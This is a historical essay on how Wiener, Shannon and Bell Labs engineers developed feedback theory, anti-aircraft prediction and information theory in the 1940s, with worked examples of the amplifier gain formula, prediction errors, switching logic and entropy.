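# Cybernetics and information theory in the 1940s and 1950s: how Wiener and Shannon came to describe organisms and machines in the same terms

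## The study of machines and organisms before 1940

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Information theory is the mathematics of measuring messages and the channels that carry them. Both took shape in the United States in the 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1947, and Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the founding paper of information theory in 1948. Over the following decade, biologists, psychologists and engineers applied a shared vocabulary (message, feedback, noise, code, capacity) to nerve cells, guns, telephone lines, computers and genes. They disagreed about what science gained and lost by describing animals and machines in the same terms.

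Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen with a dissertation on mathematical logic. He studied with Bertrand Russell in England and David Hilbert in Germany, worked for the US Army at its Aberdeen proving ground in 1918, and then made his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His early research there dealt with random processes such as the jitter of particles in a fluid. Wiener openly compared organisms with machines and made the comparison a research programme. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, reproduce his example of a person picking up a pencil. The arm moves so that its distance from the pencil shrinks at each stage, without the person choosing which muscles to contract. This requires the eyes and muscles to keep sending the nervous system signals about the remaining distance.

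Shannon (1916–2001) graduated from the University of Michigan in 1936 and moved to MIT, where he helped run a large calculating machine and wrote a master's thesis on switching circuits. He joined Bell Labs in 1941, worked on cryptography during the war, and developed a theory of communication that measures messages without regard to their meaning. He also compared organisms with machines, but mostly through experiments and devices, including a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze. In the 1950s he warned other scientists against applying his theory too broadly.

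Many people now describe the brain as an "information processor", but the phrase came later than most of the work behind it. Xiong and Proctor date the information-processing approach in psychology to the 1950s. In *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information* (1985), the historian Aspray applied the term to the wartime pioneers' picture of brains and computers, putting one label on a view that had formed gradually. A scientist can accept that information is measurable in bits without accepting that thought consists of operations on symbols, or the reverse.

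### Feedback and oscillation

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature the occupant has set. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room reaches the set temperature. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal produces a signal that triggers an action to reduce the gap. Engineers had used the principle long before they had a theory of it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering, opens with the governor of a steam engine, which has two balls that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. When it slows, they drop and let in more steam.

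Feedback can also make errors grow or recur. If a heating and cooling unit reads the temperature every ten minutes and changes it, over the next ten, by exactly the error, a room 8 degrees too cold reaches the right temperature in one step. If the unit applies two and a half times the correction needed, the room goes from 8 degrees too cold to 12 too warm, then 18 too cold, then 27 too warm. Delay can cause swings even when the correction is the right size. If the unit uses readings that are ten minutes old, the room stays 8 degrees too cold for the first ten minutes, because no earlier reading exists, and reaches the right temperature after twenty. But the unit is still correcting for the old reading, so the room becomes 8 degrees too warm. It then swings back, and the cycle repeats every hour for as long as the unit runs. Halving the correction makes these swings die away. Engineers called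 such swings "hunting" in governors and "singing" in telephone amplifiers, where they were audible.

A servomechanism is a machine that controls its own output by negative feedback, usually so that a strong motor copies the position of something too weak to do the work itself, as in a ship's power steering. Mindell describes one that Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, and his teacher Vannevar Bush used in a calculating machine of 1927. The machine found integrals with a meter of the kind that measures household electricity. The meter's delicate spinning disk could not drive the next part without losing accuracy, so a motor followed its rotation and did the driving. In 1934 Hazen published a general theory of servomechanisms in a paper that Bennett (1984), in *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, ranks among the most influential in the history of control engineering.

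Bush's machines were analogue, meaning that a continuously varying quantity, such as the angle of a shaft, represented a number in the problem. A digital device works by separate all-or-none states, such as a switch being open or closed. Bush and his colleagues knew the digital method from office adding machines, called it "numerical", and thought it inferior for their purpose. Problems in physics involved curves, and a machine that worked directly on curves spared the engineer the labour of converting them to figures and back. Their view was reasonable given the machines of the 1920s. The differential analyzer that Bush's group finished in 1931 chained six stages of integration with an accuracy of about one part in a thousand.

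### Homeostasis, reflexes and behaviour

Physiologists also studied regulation. In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard argued that a complex animal can live independently of its surroundings because it keeps the fluid around its cells nearly constant. Walter Cannon, a Harvard physiologist whom Wiener knew from youth, developed the idea and in 1926 coined the word *homeostasis* for this constancy. Body temperature is the standard example, since people sweat when they are too hot and shiver when they are too cold.

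Homeostasis plainly resembles the working of a thermostat, and textbooks now present it that way. According to the 2024 paper *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, that picture came from the cyberneticists, not from Cannon. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, likewise object that the cyberneticists narrowed a broad account of physiological regulation to negative feedback. Cannon had given a large place, for example, to the body's reserves, such as the sugar that the liver stores after a meal and releases later. Such a store needs control, but the store is as much a part of the explanation as the control. The engineers' terms gave physiologists a definite mechanism that they could test, but a less complete picture of how a body stays alive.

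Researchers studying the nervous system started from the reflex arc. A tap below the knee stretches a muscle, a sensory nerve carries impulses to the spinal cord, a motor nerve carries impulses back, and the leg kicks. Charles Sherrington's *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906) showed how such reflexes combine and inhibit one another. In its simplest form, though, the arc runs one way, from stimulus to response. It leaves out how the movement changes what the senses register next, an effect Wiener stressed in his example of the pencil.

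Behaviourism, which John B. Watson set out in a 1919 textbook, was the dominant school of American psychology in this period. Behaviourists wanted psychologists to test their theories against outward behaviour alone. Most of them distrusted talk of purpose because nobody can observe a purpose directly, and because an explanation such as "the rat ran in order to reach the food" seems to make a future event the cause of a present one. The behaviourist Edward Tolman was an exception, and published *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* in 1932. Stricter behaviourists thought an explanation should name a stimulus and a response and leave out the goal.

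### Telephone engineering

Telephone companies came to feedback while trying to reduce distortion. Long lines needed amplifiers at intervals, and every vacuum-tube amplifier of the 1920s slightly distorted the signal, so speech became unintelligible after passing through many of them. Harold Black, a young engineer at Bell Labs, worked on the problem for years. By his own account, which *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* repeats, the answer came to him on 2 August 1927 on a ferry across the Hudson, and he wrote it down on a page of his newspaper.

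Black's idea was to build an amplifier far stronger than necessary and give the excess away. Suppose the tubes multiply a signal by *A*, and the circuit subtracts a fraction *f* of the output from the input. Then

output = *A* × (input − *f* × output), and so output = input × *A* / (1 + *Af*).

With *A* at 100,000 and *f* at one tenth, the whole amplifier multiplies its input by 9.999. If ageing tubes lose half their strength, so that *A* falls to 50,000, it multiplies by 9.998. The tubes' unreliability hardly matters because the result depends almost entirely on *f*, which is set by simple, stable components. Black's *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (1934) reports that a change of supply voltage that would have altered an ordinary amplifier's gain by about 0.7 decibels altered his by less than 0.01 decibels. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, connected seventy of the amplifiers in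 series.

Other engineers thought it absurd to throw away amplification they had worked so hard to get, and they expected the circuit to sing. They had reason to worry, because a signal takes time to go round the loop, and at some frequency the delay amounts to half a cycle, so the feedback adds to the input instead of subtracting from it. Black's experiments confirmed the danger but showed that his simple rule for predicting it was inadequate, and he took the matter to Harry Nyquist, a Swedish-born physicist at the parent company, AT&T. In 1932 Nyquist published a test that did not require trying out the finished amplifier. The engineer opens the loop, measures how much it strengthens and delays each frequency, and plots the results as a curve. If the curve encloses one particular point, the amplifier will sing once the loop is closed.

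Black did not see the amplifier as a relative of the governor, though Mindell shows that he could have. Between 1927 and 1929, H. M. Stoller, who worked in the same laboratory, published papers on controlling the motors of sound-film equipment. He compared his regulator with the steam-engine governor and explained that a governor hunts if it is too sensitive. Yet Black's early papers do not mention governors, and Bell Labs' other feedback theorists did not mention them for at least ten years. The American Society for Cybernetics' *History of Cybernetics* claims that by the 1940s the older lines of work had "practically guaranteed" the rise of something like cybernetics. The materials did exist, but if engineers in one laboratory could work on hunting and singing for a decade without treating them as one problem, a union of engineering with physiology was hardly inevitable.

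Loose comparisons between telephones and bodies circulated at Bell Labs. In 1925 the company magazine printed a cross-section of a telephone cable next to one of a human spinal cord and noted that their functions were similar. The following year it called the automatic switching network "A Mechanical Brain". These comparisons were based on appearance and general purpose, and nobody could calculate anything from them.

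The measurement of information came from the study of telegraph speed. A message here is a sequence of measurable events in time, such as pulses on a wire, and noise is any disturbance that alters the sequence on the way. In 1924 Nyquist showed that the speed of a telegraph line grows with the logarithm of the number of different current values the sender can use. Compared with two values, four double the speed and eight triple it. The reason is easier to see in bits, a unit introduced later. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the toss of a fair coin. Picking one of eight values takes three such choices, because each choice halves the number of values left, so a pulse with eight possible values can carry three bits.

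Ralph Hartley, also of Bell Labs, generalized the measure in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He set aside meaning, which he considered psychological, and counted only the symbols the sender could have chosen. The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* reprints his example, the sentence "Apples are red". The first word rules out all other fruit, the second directs attention to some property of apples, and the third rules out the other colours. Hartley's measure was the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. A string of ten letters from an alphabet of 26 could be any of about 141 trillion sequences, which comes to 47 bits. He also showed that the amount of information a line can carry is proportional to the range of frequencies it passes multiplied by the time available.

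Hartley did not allow for how often each letter occurs, so in his measure a *q* counts for as much as an *e*. Nyquist recognised that noise slows a line down but did not work out by how much. Mindell finds no further Bell Labs papers on the subject until 1948, when Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, named the work of Nyquist and Hartley as his basis and addressed both letter frequency and noise.

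### Relay circuits as logic

Shannon's first contribution was to the design of relay circuits. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes, so that the current in one circuit can operate a switch in another. Telephone exchanges and industrial controls contained many relays, and engineers designed the wiring largely by trial and error. In his master's thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon showed that the algebra George Boole had devised for logic in the nineteenth century describes such circuits exactly. He signed the thesis in August 1937 and received the degree in 1940.

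Two switches can be connected to a lamp in series, one after the other on a single wire, or in parallel, each on its own branch.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp with switches in series | Lamp with switches in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | off | off |
| open | closed | off | on |
| closed | open | off | on |
| closed | closed | on | on |

A lamp wired in series with two switches, A and B, lights only when A *and* B are closed. If the switches are in parallel, the lamp lights when A *or* B is closed. If "closed" stands for "true", as in modern textbooks, the series circuit computes the logical AND and the parallel circuit computes OR. Shannon used the opposite convention in his thesis, writing 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one. A series connection therefore represented "or", because a series path is open if either switch is open. In the published version, *A Symbolic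 Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), he explained that this choice made the algebra easier to handle and that the theorems would be the same either way.

Shannon's method let a designer write a circuit as an equation, simplify the equation, and draw the smaller circuit that it described. One of his examples reduces a circuit from thirteen contacts to six. Another uses relay logic to add numbers in binary notation, which has only the digits 0 and 1. In each column the circuit takes in two digits and a carry. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of these are 1, and the circuit carries a 1 to the next column if at least two of them are.

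Shannon concluded that relays can carry out automatically any operation that someone can describe completely, in a finite number of steps, with words such as "if", "or" and "and". His examples were a combination lock, a vote counter, an adder and a machine for finding the smallest factor of every whole number up to 100 million. J. P. Kulik had spent twenty years on a table of primes up to that number, but it contained too many errors to be worth publishing. Shannon estimated that his machine would take about two months.

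## The anti-aircraft predictor and the 1943 theory of purpose

Wiener's comparison of machines with organisms grew out of a problem in gunnery. When German aircraft began bombing Britain in 1940, engineers in the United States turned to improving anti-aircraft guns. A heavy shell took about twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. In that time a plane at 200 miles per hour flew more than a mile, so the gunners had to aim at the point where plane and shell would arrive together. They had no time to calculate this by hand, so the crew tracked the plane and a machine called a director computed the aim, usually by assuming the plane would keep flying in a straight line.

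In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explains why a straight line was a good first guess at a plane's path. A plane that keeps turning takes longer to do its job and stays in danger longer, so a pilot flies as straight as he can until the first shell bursts. After that he will probably swerve, but only within limits. Too sharp a turn would make him lose consciousness or break up the plane, the plane responds slowly to its controls, and a man under fire tends to repeat what he learned in training. Wiener thought these limits might make even a curved path regular enough for a machine to predict.

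In December 1940 the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Vannevar Bush had founded that year to organise military research, gave Wiener a contract to study prediction. Wiener hired Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked for IBM and for Sperry, a maker of gun directors.

### Choosing the best guess

Wiener's first design was an electrical network that came as close as possible to perfect anticipation. He tested it on Bush's differential analyzer, using courses made of straight segments. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942), his final report to the NDRC, says that the network predicted well along a straight stretch but overshot enormously when the course changed direction. Adding stages made it more accurate on the straight but made the overshoot grow exponentially.

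Simple arithmetic shows the cause. Suppose the trackers report the plane's position once a second and the predictor must look twenty seconds ahead. The simplest rule adds twenty times the distance the plane covered in the last second to its present position. This rule is exact for a plane on a steady course, but if one reading is a yard too far forward, the prediction lands 21 yards too far forward. A second later, when the faulty reading is the earlier of the two, the prediction lands 20 yards too far back. A more refined rule also allows for acceleration, so it is exact for a steadily accelerating plane, but the same one-yard error throws three successive predictions off by 231 yards forward, 440 back and 210 forward.

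The rule that follows a smooth curve best does worst on a rough one, and real courses were always somewhat rough because of gusts of wind and the trackers' unsteady hands. Wiener compared the conflict to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact measurement of a particle's position makes its momentum less certain. The engineer has to give up some accuracy for stability, and needs statistics to decide how much, because the right amount depends on how rough the courses usually are.

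Wiener treated the flight path as a time series, a sequence of measurements in order of time, and looked for the predictor that would do best on average for series of that kind. He first worked out how strongly each position depends on earlier ones. For a delay of three seconds, for example, he multiplied each value by the value three seconds later and averaged the products over the whole record. He called this average the autocorrelation at that delay. His prediction was a weighted sum of the present value and recent past ones. He found the weights that make the average squared error smallest by solving a set of equations whose only data are the autocorrelations, so he needed no theory of why the pilot flies as he does.

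A small example shows what the method gains. Take a series that varies around zero with a variance (the average of the squared values) of 1, and suppose that successive values have a correlation of 0.5. Let the guess for the next value be *a* times the present one. The average squared error is then

1 − 2*a* × 0.5 + *a*² = 1 − *a* + *a*².

This is smallest when *a* is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.75. Guessing "no change" sets *a* to 1 and gives an error of 1.0, no better than ignoring the present value and guessing zero every time. The best guess is only half the present value because half of any unusual value tends to disappear by the next step. If the correlation is 0.9, however, the best guess has an error of 0.19 and "no change" has 0.20. When a series changes slowly, guessing "no change" is nearly as good as the best guess, and this turned out to matter for aircraft.

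Wiener and Bigelow applied the same reasoning to noise. Suppose a quantity varies around zero with a variance of 4, and the instrument adds unrelated errors with a variance of 1. Taking each reading at face value gives an average squared error of 1, and multiplying each reading by four fifths reduces it to 0.8. The right multiplier depends on the statistics of both the message and the noise, so the designer of a telephone filter and the designer of a gun predictor face the same mathematical problem. Wiener concluded from this that control and communication engineering both deal with messages, whether a wire, a linkage or a nerve carries them.

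Wiener wrote up the theory in a report that the NDRC circulated under restriction in February 1942. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had found an essentially similar method somewhat earlier, but Wiener learned this only when his own work was well under way.

Wiener knew that his measure of error did not fit gunnery. A shell that bursts 200 yards from a plane is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet squaring the errors makes the second miss count about 77 times as much. He would have preferred to maximise the number of hits, but found no manageable mathematics for it. The theory also assumed a very long record of the past, but Mindell points out that a gun crew could track a plane for only a few seconds before needing an answer.

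### Trials of the predictor

Bigelow built a laboratory substitute for a pilot. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to keep a second spot on it. To make the task too hard to do accurately, Bigelow had the control set the speed of the operator's spot instead of its position, and added a mechanism that falsified how the control felt. The operator's errors produced a wandering curve somewhat like the track of a plane. A circuit predicted how the curve would continue, using constants derived from the autocorrelation of earlier runs.

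On 1 July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the device to the NDRC's fire-control section. George Stibitz, a Bell Labs mathematician who supervised the project, operated it and later recalled feeling that it was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who headed the section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The demonstration showed that a person struggling with a difficult control makes errors in a regular pattern, but not that a bomber crew does the same, and the section asked for evidence from real flights.

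Wiener and Bigelow toured military sites and brought back records of two practice flights, numbers 303 and 304, from the Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina. In December 1942 Wiener compared his statistical method with a much simpler rule for predicting a plane's position twenty seconds ahead. The simpler rule draws a line from the plane's position ten seconds ago to its present position and extends the line by twice its length. Because the two positions are ten seconds apart, a one-yard error in either one shifts the prediction by at most three yards.

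Any prediction within forty yards counted as a hit. On flight 303, the statistical method scored 43 and the simple rule scored 41, but Wiener had computed his weights from that flight. When he applied the same weights to flight 304, the statistical method scored 48 and the simple rule scored 53. Bigelow had concluded the month before that the method had no practical use in fire control at that time.

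In January 1943 Wiener reported a further trial, with weights drawn from both flights. The trial started from a method by Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs, which extends a line from a recorded earlier position of the plane through its present one.

| Method | Hits on flight 303 | Hits on flight 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode's line from the start of the course | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Bode's line from the point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
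| Bode's line with a statistical correction for sideways error | 23 | 49 | 72 |

The choice of remembered point mattered far more than the statistics. Moving it from the start of the course to ten seconds in the past nearly doubled the hits, and engineers could make that change with simple circuits.

Wiener advised against building special apparatus. He thought the main obstacle was that a plane has a good chance of changing its pattern of flight during the twenty seconds a shell is in the air, and no analysis of its past flight can reveal such a change. His method would do better at shorter range, but there it had to compete with light automatic guns, whose glowing tracer bullets let the gunner correct his aim directly. He judged evasive flight at 10,000 feet or more too curved to be worth predicting. Two flights were too few to base a design on, and a proper study would need dozens of courses,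 probably hundreds. Wiener recommended such a study only as a long-term programme, since he expected no great improvement in time for the war.

By its own measure of error, Wiener's method was the best possible one using ten seconds of past data on the flight that supplied its weights. Because it barely beat straight-line extrapolation even on that flight, Wiener inferred that existing directors were already closer to the limit of accuracy than he and most workers in the field had supposed. The committee ended the project in January 1943. According to Mindell, Wiener's two contracts had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the section spent.

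### Shannon, Blackman and Bode

Shannon worked on the same problem for the same committee. In 1940 Weaver gave him a contract to study two existing anti-aircraft directors, one from Sperry and one from the army's Frankford Arsenal. Mindell describes the five papers that followed, most of them about making the machines track more smoothly. Shannon redrew the gears and shafts as electrical circuits because he found circuits easier to reason about. He analysed the smoothing mechanisms as feedback loops. In 1941 he joined Bell Labs, where engineers were building a director with electrical computing circuits in place of gears.

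There he worked with Bode and another engineer, Ralph Blackman, on a general treatment of smoothing that they completed for the committee's final reports in 1946. They treated the true course of the plane as a signal and the trackers' errors as noise, as a telephone engineer would. But they doubted that the statistics of a flight stay constant enough for Wiener's theory to apply. A pilot typically flies a steady course, then turns on to another, and readings from before the turn become misleading. A good predictor should therefore use only a limited stretch of the recent past. This is consistent with Bode's ten-second line having done better than the line from the start.

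Shannon and Wiener had both applied the mathematics of communication to gunnery. Shannon compared machines with other machines, such as gears with circuits. Wiener extended the comparison to living bodies because the pilot and the gun crew were parts of the system he had to describe.

### Purpose as a kind of control

Wiener and Bigelow came to think that people steer their movements by feedback, as a ship's steering engine does. Wiener already knew a physiologist he could ask about this, Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican colleague of Walter Cannon at Harvard Medical School. Rosenblueth ran monthly dinners at which young scientists discussed scientific method, and Wiener had attended them for years.

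In January 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page paper without equations. They proposed to study any object, living or not, by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), leaving its inner structure aside. "Teleology" is the philosophers' term for explanation by purposes or ends. They arrived at their version of it by dividing behavior into two classes according to whether it had a given property, then dividing the class that had it by another property, and so on.

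| Question about the behaviour | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy? | Active | Passive, like a stone that someone throws |
| Can an observer interpret it as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Random |
| Do signals from the goal modify it on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological", like a torpedo that seeks its target | Non-feedback, like a snake's strike at a frog |
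| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat that runs to head off a mouse | Non-predictive, like an amoeba that follows a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also ranked predictive behaviour by the number of paths that the animal or machine must foresee. A cat chasing a mouse foresees the mouse's path. A person who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggested that human beings might differ from other mammals partly in being able to foresee more paths.

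The paper defines purpose in two ways. Broadly, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that this was vague. More narrowly, teleological behaviour is controlled by negative feedback. They did not fully separate the two definitions. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but then described a snake's strike, which is too fast for its eyes to guide, as purposeful without it.

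The narrow definition answered the behaviourists' objection that explaining an action by its purpose puts the cause after the effect. In a feedback system, the present error causes the movement. A torpedo turns left because its instruments register that the target lies to the left, and the explanation does not depend on the target's eventual destruction. A behaviourist could accept this account because both the error and the movement can be observed.

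The authors claimed only that machines and animals fall into the same broad classes of behaviour, and they found deep differences in structure. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other large molecules, and machines largely of metal. A machine achieves much by doing one thing very fast, while an organism uses many parts at once. A television receiver of the time built its picture from a single point that it updated about 20 million times a second. The human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, although the fastest nerve fibre carries only about a thousand impulses a second.

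### Tremor and the cat experiment

If people control their movements by feedback, that control should fail in the ways that feedback fails. Feedback can fail because the signal is lost. For example, syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy the nerves that report the position of the limbs, leaving a patient unable to pick up a pencil without watching his hand. Feedback can also overcorrect, as a governor does when it hunts, making the engine run too fast and then too slow. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes a patient overshoot in a voluntary movement and swing uncontrollably. He answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

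The 1943 paper describes a patient with an injured cerebellum who shows no obvious disorder at rest. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes near, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

This was the comparison's first success, and it carries more weight because Wiener and Bigelow predicted the illness from the way servomechanisms fail, before they learned that it existed. But similar behavior is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since many systems oscillate, and the authors measured nothing. Neuroscientists now think that the cerebellum learns to predict the results of movements and adjust commands in advance, because signals from the limbs arrive too late to guide fast movement. The authors were therefore right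 to connect the cerebellum with the control of error, but they left out prediction and learning.

In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth, working in Mexico, tested the idea quantitatively, as Wiener reports in *Cybernetics*. They studied clonus, a rhythmic contraction that can occur when a reflex like the knee jerk keeps repeating because the muscle stretches again each time it relaxes. They detached one end of a cat's thigh muscle, fixed it to a lever under a known load, and tapped it to start the oscillation. In many experiments they gave the cat strychnine, which strengthens reflexes. They then analyzed the circuit of muscle and nerve as an engineer would analyze a servomechanism and calculated how fast it should oscillate.

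The calculation gave 13.9 oscillations per second. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30 and mostly lay between 12 and 17, and Wiener called the agreement excellent. The agreement is good, but the test was not strict, since a number picked at random between 7 and 30 would fall between 12 and 17 about one time in five. A single calculated figure also cannot explain why some muscles oscillated four times as fast as others. Wiener and Rosenblueth also had some freedom in setting up the model. The engineers' equations roughly described the circuit only when the two men used the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses per second instead of the number itself.

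Another of their findings is better evidence for feedback. Changing the load on the muscle altered the rate much less than they had expected. If the muscle were simply bouncing like a weight on a spring, quadrupling the load would halve the rate. The small effect of the load suggests that the rate depended largely on delays in the nerves and the muscle. However, the experiment could not confirm the theory of purpose tremor, because the experimenters had cut the connection between the cat's brain and the part of the spinal cord that served the muscle. They had studied a reflex that the cerebellum could not affect.

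### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that under the 1943 definition of behaviour even a perfectly still object behaves, so long as other things move around it. He had a similar complaint about purpose, and the historian Peter Galison recounts some of his examples in a 2003 interview, Najafi's *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison*. An old clock stops for good just as the New Year begins, and a brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Both end in a definite relation to another event, and an observer could interpret either as directed to that end. Taylor also asked whether somebody could make a roulette wheel purposeful by weighting its rim with lead.

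Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a weighted wheel is purposeful but passive, unlike a guided missile, which is active. They also held that for scientific purposes a human being does not differ from a machine. Calling the wheel purposeful changed their scheme, because in the 1943 paper only active behaviour could be purposeful. They would have done better to fall back on the narrow definition, which excludes Taylor's cases without any adjustment. No signal from the passer-by corrects the fall of the brick, and nothing in the clock registers how far off the New Year is.

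Taylor granted in his rejoinder that the reply had clarified their view, but he raised the harder problem of who decides which of a machine's many results is its goal. A heating system keeps a room at 20 degrees, and it also burns oil and makes clicking noises. People call the temperature its goal because they wanted a warm room, so the purpose may belong to them. Wiener too later came to worry seriously about the difference between what people want and what their machine pursues.

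An engineer can reasonably answer that the temperature is the goal because the thermostat measures it and because the system restores it when somebody opens a window. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes the first reason by ignoring the system's inner structure. The second reason remains, but testing it requires an experimenter to interfere with the system, not merely watch it.

In Taylor's own account, a purposeful act comes from a desire for some result and a belief that the act will bring it about. He used "belief" loosely enough that a man who sits down without thinking, and whose chair then collapses, counts as having believed it would hold him. He observed that people do not discover their own purposes by watching themselves behave, though the 1943 method seems to imply that they do. He also pointed out that in 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had defended nearly the same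 thesis as Wiener's, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

Taylor was right about the ordinary meaning of "purpose". A person can have a purpose and do nothing about it, which negative feedback does not explain. But feedback does explain why a hand might shake as it reaches for a glass, which a physiologist cannot explain by beliefs and desires. The definition served as a theory of how organisms move towards a goal, but not of how they come to have one.

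### Galison and the enemy pilot

Galison argues that the war had a lasting influence on this theory. In Najafi's interview he distinguishes Wiener's enemy from two others in Allied thinking, the subhuman monster of racist propaganda and the anonymous inhabitant of a bombed city. Wiener's enemy was a skilled, calculating opponent whom nobody on the ground could see or question. The defenders could observe only the plane's motion, and it made no difference to them whether a swerve came from the pilot, the machine or the wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane as a single "black box", a device known only by its inputs and outputs. He then described the Allied gunner in the same way and, within a few years, human beings in general. In 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring sent him a list of fourteen psychological functions to reduce to circuits. Galison warns that anyone who adopts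 cybernetics takes on more of this military picture than they may realise.

Some of this fits the record well. The 1943 paper's method leaves inner structure aside, which suits an observer who can see only the plane. The paper's first example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo. Wiener wrote that he and Bigelow needed to know the characteristics of both the gun crew and the pilot.

Wiener's reports to the NDRC fit Galison's account less well. The flights he analysed were practice runs in North Carolina on roughly straight courses, and he advised against trying to predict an enemy who was dodging. Galison also describes a machine that started with no data and learned each pilot's habits afresh, but the predictor Wiener tested on flight 304 used weights he had calculated beforehand from flight 303. He wanted data from many more courses so that engineers could fix the weights in the design.

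Engineers had also begun to describe their own side's gunners as servomechanisms, independently of any attempt to model the enemy pilot. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, the MIT engineer who had published the theory of servomechanisms, visited the army's anti-aircraft research facilities. He wrote to Weaver afterwards that the section should learn as much as possible about "the human being as a servo". A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Labs analysed a gunner's eye, brain, muscles and handwheel as a single feedback loop and asked when it would start to oscillate. Mindell, who reports both documents, concludes that Wiener gave eloquent expression to an idea already spreading among engineers and psychologists.

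The practice of ignoring what goes on inside a person is also older than the problem of predicting an unseen pilot. Behaviourists had recommended it for decades, even though they could have questioned the people they studied. Galison accepts some of this, saying that cybernetics could have arisen differently and that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used feedback to understand societies rather than to aim weapons. Wiener seldom cited Black, Nyquist or Hazen, which helped to make the predictor look like the theory's only origin.

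## Shannon's theory of communication and the guessing of English

During part of the war, Shannon treated the course of an aircraft as a signal and the trackers' errors as noise. In 1948 he published a general theory of messages in two parts in the Bell Labs technical journal. The engineer's basic problem, he wrote, is to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. Shannon kept Hartley's logarithmic measure and extended it to symbols of unequal frequency and to noisy lines. He called its unit the *bit*, a word suggested by the statistician John Tukey.

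Shannon divided every communication system into five parts. An information source produces the message. A transmitter turns it into a signal the channel can carry, as a telephone turns changes of air pressure into an electric current. The channel may be a pair of wires or a beam of light, and noise may alter the signal on the way. The receiver reverses what the transmitter did and delivers the message to the destination, "the person (or thing)" for whom the sender intended it.

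Shannon excluded meaning from his theory in the second paragraph of his paper. Messages often refer to things in the world, but the designer of a telegraph line does not know which messages people will send and has to provide for all of them. Shannon's measure of information therefore depends on the range of possible messages and how likely each one is. A 40-bit message takes as long to send as any other 40-bit message, even if it is false, trivial or nonsensical.

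### Entropy

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each letter is independent of the one before. By Hartley's count, a choice among four letters is always worth two bits. Shannon gave less weight to a letter that the receiver could have expected. In his measure a symbol with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so A carries one bit, B two, and C and D three each. The entropy of the source, written *H*, is the average over all the symbols, each weighted by its probability:

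*H* = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Shannon gave a code of zeros and ones that reaches this figure exactly.

| Letter | Probability | Information in bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The digits need no spaces between letters because no letter's code is the beginning of another's, so the string 011010 can only mean ACB. A thousand letters take about 1,750 digits on average, compared with 2,000 in a plain code of two digits per letter, and no code can average fewer. Telegraphers had long used the same principle by giving the single dot to E and long signals to Q and Z.

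Shannon proved that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. A small change in the probabilities should make only a small difference to the uncertainty. When all the alternatives are equally likely, having more of them should mean more uncertainty. Splitting a choice into two steps should not change the total. For example, a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an uncertainty of 1.46 bits, whether the chooser makes it all at once or first tosses a coin and then, half of the time, makes a second choice with odds of two to one. Shannon wrote, however, that the real justification of the definition lay in its consequences.

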